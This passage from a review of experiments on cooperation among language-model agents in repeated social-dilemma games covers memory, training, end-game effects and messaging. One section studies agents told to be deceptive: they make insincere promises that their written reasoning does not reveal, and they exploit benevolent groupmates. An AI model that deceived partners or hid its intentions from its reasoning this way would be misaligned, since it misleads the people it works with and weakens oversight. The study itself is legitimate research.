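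Qwen3-235B also produced an unusually clear end drop. Its agents gave 2 units each round until the last, when almost all of them gave nothing, so its groups reached the target in only 2% of games. This looks like backward induction, but it can greatly reduce an agent's expected payoff. For example, if everyone has given 2 units each round and the other five do so again, an agent that also gives 2 keeps 20 for certain. If it gives nothing, it has 22 units but, with a 90% risk of losing them all, keeps only 2.2 on average. Qwen3-235B's agents skipped the last contribution as often when the group needed it as when it didn't, so they seem to have been reacting to the round number.

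One such agent can make an otherwise reliable group fail. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

Other models show no drop in contributions at the end. Teo's largest model almost always kept contributing even when the prompt announced the last round. Teo points out that the models in a larger benchmark by Affonso did collapse to defection in the last round, and suggests that backward induction may appear only in more capable models. Huynh's experiment can't settle this because it used models of the kind that companies might run in large numbers, two of them without extended reasoning, and so doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would play.

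## 2025 to 2026: Why language models' cooperation falls, holds or swings

Language models' contributions rise in some games and fall in others, but the games differ in so many ways that comparing them can't identify the cause. Several experiments from 2026 change one feature at a time. This is easier with language models than with people, because an agent's only record of earlier rounds is its prompt, and a researcher can shorten that record or replace it with an invented one. Some of these experiments use two-player or network games, which provide weaker evidence about public goods games because a player in a pair can respond to one partner without affecting anyone else.

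### How much of the past agents can see

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied the number of past rounds that agents could see, from none to 80. They tested seven open models in four games of up to 500 rounds, always among copies of the same model. The prompts asked for high long-run earnings and gave a 99% chance of another round. One of the four was a public goods game in which three players each gave or kept a single unit, with an MPCR of 0.5. The percentages of decisions to give, averaged over whole games, were:

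| Rounds visible | 0 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 11 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8 | 74 | 75 | 53 |
| Mistral-7B | 66 | 75 | 60 | 50 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 4 | 83 | 63 | 46 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 | 44 | 20 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 75 | 23 | 4 |

Six of the seven models gave little when they saw no past rounds, unlike the students in Bari, who gave 41% without seeing results. With two rounds visible, all seven gave more. Longer records then reduced contributions in five models and made almost no difference to the other two. Across the four games, Liu and colleagues count cooperation as declining in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

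These averages cover whole games, so they don't directly show whether contributions fell from round to round. But Liu and colleagues also report average earnings weighted toward the early rounds, from which we can calculate a contribution rate with the same weighting. For Llama-4-Scout with 80 visible rounds, this rate is about 64%, compared with 46% unweighted, so its contributions must have fallen during the game. With two visible rounds, the weighted and unweighted rates are almost equal.

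To test whether long prompts reduced cooperation simply by being harder for models to handle, the researchers used a two-player trust game, in which one player can entrust money to another. They showed agents 80 rounds but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, though the prompt was as long as before, so the agents were responding to what the record contained. An agent that sees two rounds no longer sees a defection after two cooperative rounds, while one that sees 80 keeps it in view for well over the length of an experiment with people.

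The researchers also mixed memory lengths within a group in the public goods game. When one GPT-OSS-20B agent had a memory of two rounds and its two groupmates had a memory of 80, it contributed 33 percentage points more often than they did. All three played the same game, so the difference must come from memory length.

### Training after the first stage

Developers first produce a base model by training a language model to predict text. They then train it on example answers, and usually after that on people's preferences or on rewards. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared models from all three stages in seven families of small open models. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds and saw either the previous two rounds or the previous forty.

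Across six games with two options each, the longer record lowered cooperation by an average of about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points in models trained on example answers and 11 points in the preference- or reward-trained models. Most of the difference between base models and the preference- or reward-trained models appeared with training on example answers, and the further 3 points could be due to chance.

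In the public goods game, which had three or five players, the average percentages of decisions to give with forty visible rounds were:

| MPCR | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 57 | 57 | 59 | 60 |
| After example answers | 34 | 35 | 39 | 43 |
| After preferences or rewards | 31 | 36 | 39 | 42 |

The later models gave less than the base models but, like people, gave more when the return was higher. One possible explanation for the memory result is therefore that further training made the models respond more to the game in general, rather than to past defections in particular. A base model that responded little to the rules would give slightly more than half the time at any return and would hardly react to the record either. This can't be the whole explanation, since cooperation fell by 6 and 8 points in two of the seven base models when the record was longer.

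A single-round test can misrepresent how a model behaves in a long game. In one-shot public goods decisions, the models trained on preferences or rewards contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than those trained only on example answers. In repeated play they contributed 0.8 percentage points less often, although results varied widely between model families.

Differences between commercial models also suggest that training affects cooperation. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. Cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, both small OpenAI models, but rose from 8% in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models therefore aren't consistently more or less cooperative. But successive commercial models differ in size and data as well as post-training,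 so these comparisons can't show which difference changed cooperation.

### Knowing which round is the last

Most of the games in Affonso's study had a known length of ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly every first round and still did so 57% of the time in the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, stayed above 54% until round 9 and never cooperated in round 10. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time throughout. These figures combine two-player prisoner's dilemmas, four-player public goods games and a few other games, so they don't show how much of these patterns comes from public goods games.

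Affonso suggests that Claude Opus treats cooperation as valuable in itself, though he allows that it may simply not reason backwards from the last round. The decline to 57% may also have little to do with the game ending. Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro faced only fixed programs, some of which often defect, and played each of them once per game. Claude Opus cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. By round 10 it would have stopped cooperating with the programs that often defect in any case, and it may have kept cooperating with nearly all the friendly ones.

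Gemini 3 Pro's sudden fall to zero is much better evidence of an end drop. It resembles the strategic cooperation that Kreps and colleagues described. Teo had suggested that backward induction might appear only in more capable models. But capability can't be the only condition, since Claude Opus 4.6 is also highly capable and kept cooperating.

In *COOPSHIFT*, small models given invented records of a public goods game hardly reacted to its ending. With identical records, they contributed 73.7% of the time when told that this was the last round and 73.2% when told that another would follow with 99% probability. When the records came from real games, announcing the last round lowered contributions by 6 or 7 points.

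Even without a drop at the end of a single game, cooperation might unravel over many games, as it sometimes does among people. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in two-player prisoner's dilemmas with five small open models. Five copies of each model played one another in pairs in repeated ten-round games, with anonymous records of earlier games in their prompts. The first defection did not come steadily earlier from game to game. But many agents defected early or on and off, so, like Selten and Stoecker's beginners, they often had no long run of cooperation that could unravel.

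Jung and colleagues then instructed two of the five agents to be resilient cooperators, like those in Mao's experiment. In the three reasoning models, this raised the other agents' cooperation by 9 percentage points and delayed their first defection by 0.6 rounds. In the two conventional models, the others cooperated 10 points less and defected 1.4 rounds earlier. This difference may not hold for reasoning models in general, because so few models were tested and one of the three reasoning models, Olmo-3-7B-Think, barely changed.

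One of the reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, often justified defecting by calculating the expected payoff of a single round. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, defecting earns 4*p* + 1 points on average and cooperating earns 3*p*, so defecting is always better. This is correct for one round but leaves out the effect on later ones. When the prompt included a reminder that the best choice for a round may not give the highest total, Qwen3-8B cooperated more and made its first defection later. The same reminder made little difference to Llama-3.1-8B. Ignoring later rounds was therefore part of the reason for defecting, at least for Qwen3-8B.

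### Visible contributions and committed cooperators

Hu and colleagues found that contributions by DeepSeek-V3 agents declined unless the agents could see what each of the others had given, whereas Ilami and Heydari's groups of Qwen2.5-7B did best without such information. The different models and games may explain this, but the effect of seeing contributions may also depend on the group. An agent that moves towards the contributions it sees will give more among generous agents and less among stingy ones. Hu's public condition also showed each agent's own contributions to the others, so it can't separate the effect of following others from that of concern about being watched.

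Half of Hu's groups knew the game would last ten rounds, while the other half were told it would continue indefinitely. In their analysis of the ten rounds, the researchers attribute changes in the slope to the model, visibility and the committed cooperators, but not to the game's stated length.

Hu and colleagues wanted to explain why the committed cooperators, programs that always gave everything, had stopped the decline, so they had each agent predict the others' average contribution. With two programs in the group, agents underestimated the average by 5 percentage points more than with none. They also gave about 4 points less relative to their predictions. The researchers interpret this as pessimism combined with free riding on the programs.

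Most of this follows from arithmetic. Suppose all eight agents give 59%. Each sees the other seven giving 59% and two programs giving 100%, an average of 68%, so each gives 9 points less than the rest of its group. An agent that gives less than the others must expect too little from them, give less than it expects them to give, or both, and the two estimates add up to this gap. Without the programs, the same contributions would leave no gap. The measurements show how the gap divides between prediction and behaviour, but they aren't evidence that the programs made the agents more selfish.

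### Messages between agents

When people can discuss a public goods game, they usually contribute much more. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested messaging with only one model, Gemma-3-12B. Agents played 30 rounds without knowing how many there would be, and the computer reversed 10% of their choices, so a defection could be an accident. Each agent was instructed to be neutral, benevolent or deceptive.

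In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, messages helped honest agents recover from mutual defection. A neutral agent then returned to cooperation 9% of the time without messages and 22% with them. In one game without messages, one agent returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated, and by round 20 both were defecting for good. In a game with messages, the agents defected together for two rounds, agreed to start again and mostly cooperated until the end.

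Cooperation may oscillate because players fall out of step. If two players always copy each other's last move, a single mistake makes them take turns defecting until another mistake occurs, while their average cooperation rate stays at 50%. The swings in Guzman Piedrahita's reasoning models probably had a different cause, movement between groups. The alternation appears in one illustrative game, and the researchers didn't test whether it was regular or common.

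In groups of four, however, messages helped a deceptive agent and hurt benevolent ones. Each agent either harvested apples or cleaned. Cleaning earned it nothing but kept apples available for everyone. When a deceptive agent joined three benevolent ones, messages raised its earnings from 3.8 to 7.1 points a round and lowered each benevolent agent's from 2.1 to 1.4. Unlike in a pair, a benevolent agent couldn't stop cooperating with the deceptive one without also withdrawing its cooperation from the other two.

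In two mixtures of neutral and benevolent agents, messages also reduced the group's total earnings, from 9.4 to 8.4 points and from 9.2 to 8.7, because too many agents cleaned and left apples unharvested. This couldn't happen in a linear public goods game, where another contribution always raises the group's earnings.

### Why an agent's reasons are weak evidence

Writing an explanation affects what an agent chooses, though the reason it gives may not be the cause of its choice. In *The Memory Curse*, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated in the trust game when it saw 80 rounds and gave only its decision, but cooperated 7% of the time when it had to reason first. In the public goods game, reasoning lowered Mistral-7B's contributions from nearly 100% to 50%, but raised Gemma-3-12B's from almost nothing to 53%.

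It is harder to tell which part of a model's explanation, if any, affects its choices. Models that kept cooperating used more words about the future and fewer about past events and risks. Thinking ahead may have led them to cooperate, or they may have written about the future because they were already going to cooperate. Some models mentioned defection in up to 90% of their explanations but still cooperated.

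As well as counting words, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on forward-looking explanations from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its contributions then rose from 50% to almost 100%, and it also cooperated more in the three other games. But 98% of the explanations they selected ended in a decision to contribute, so Mistral may have simply learned to cooperate rather than to think about the future.

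An explanation can also leave out what an agent is about to do. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues examined deceptive agents that had promised to cooperate, the words in their private reasoning predicted no better than chance whether they meant to keep the promise. Activity inside the network separated sincere promises from insincere ones perfectly, but this is less remarkable because the researchers measured it just as the agent was stating its choice. Only 25 of the 1,261 promises were sincere, so a more careful analysis of the explanations might have found a difference. Still, it is safer to change a supposed cause and see whether behaviour changes, as Jung and colleagues did with their reminder.

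### A human average without human individuals

A group of language models can follow the same contribution path as a human group even though its members behave unlike people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used language models to repeat a large human experiment in which each participant played a prisoner's dilemma with several neighbours in a network. One network had 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between two and sixteen. Another version of each network reshuffled the connections every round.

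The researchers first compared nine open models with the human data and chose the closest, a version of Llama 4. Like people, its agents cooperated less over the early rounds and then levelled off. Since they had chosen the model for its resemblance to the human average, this match is weak evidence that language models generally behave like people. The percentage of rounds in which each player cooperated had the following mean and standard deviation:

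| Network | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours, fixed | 37 ± 17 | 29 ± 7 |
| Two to sixteen neighbours, fixed | 41 ± 16 | 31 ± 15 |
| Four neighbours, reshuffled | 29 ± 21 | 24 ± 5 |
| Two to sixteen neighbours, reshuffled | 32 ± 21 | 36 ± 9 |

The agents varied much less than people in three of the four cases. In the first, their standard deviation was 7 points, about what luck would produce if every agent had the same 29% chance of cooperating in each of 50 rounds. The exception is the fixed network with unequal numbers of neighbours, where agents may have differed mainly because of their positions.

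The agents also responded differently from people to how many neighbours had cooperated. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random made some of the round-to-round changes more like those seen in people, but did not correct this difference. Several explanations of why people's contributions decay centre on a mixture of free riders and conditional cooperators. If copies of one model produce a similar decline without that mixture, the cause is probably different.

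### Human explanations that researchers have tested on models

Researchers have tested conditional cooperation more directly than the other explanations. Agents cooperated more when researchers filled their records with cooperation or gave them partners who always contributed. *COOPSHIFT* also tested it in the public goods game by having models make single decisions with or without records of real games. Seeing the records lowered contributions by 16 to 22 percentage points when another round was likely and by 12 to 16 points in an announced last round. A contribution in the last round can't influence anyone's later choices, so planning ahead can't explain why the records still lowered contributions there.

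But the records listed earnings as well as contributions, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the models were reacting to what others gave (conditional cooperation) or repeating whatever had earned well (payoff-based learning). None of these experiments gave some groups information only about contributions and others information only about earnings, as Burton-Chellew and Guérin did with people.

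None of these studies includes a surprise restart with the same group either. The closest is a final test by Hu and colleagues, who moved each agent to a one-shot game with nine "new strangers" and replaced its record of earlier play with a summary of its beliefs. Earlier play with committed cooperators made no significant difference to how much the agents gave. This is unsurprising if the record had been sustaining their contributions, because most of it was gone. An experimenter can tell people that a new game is starting but can't erase their memory of the old one. Researchers could restart a game between language models with the old record in the prompt for some groups and without it for others, to measure how much of any recovery comes from forgetting.
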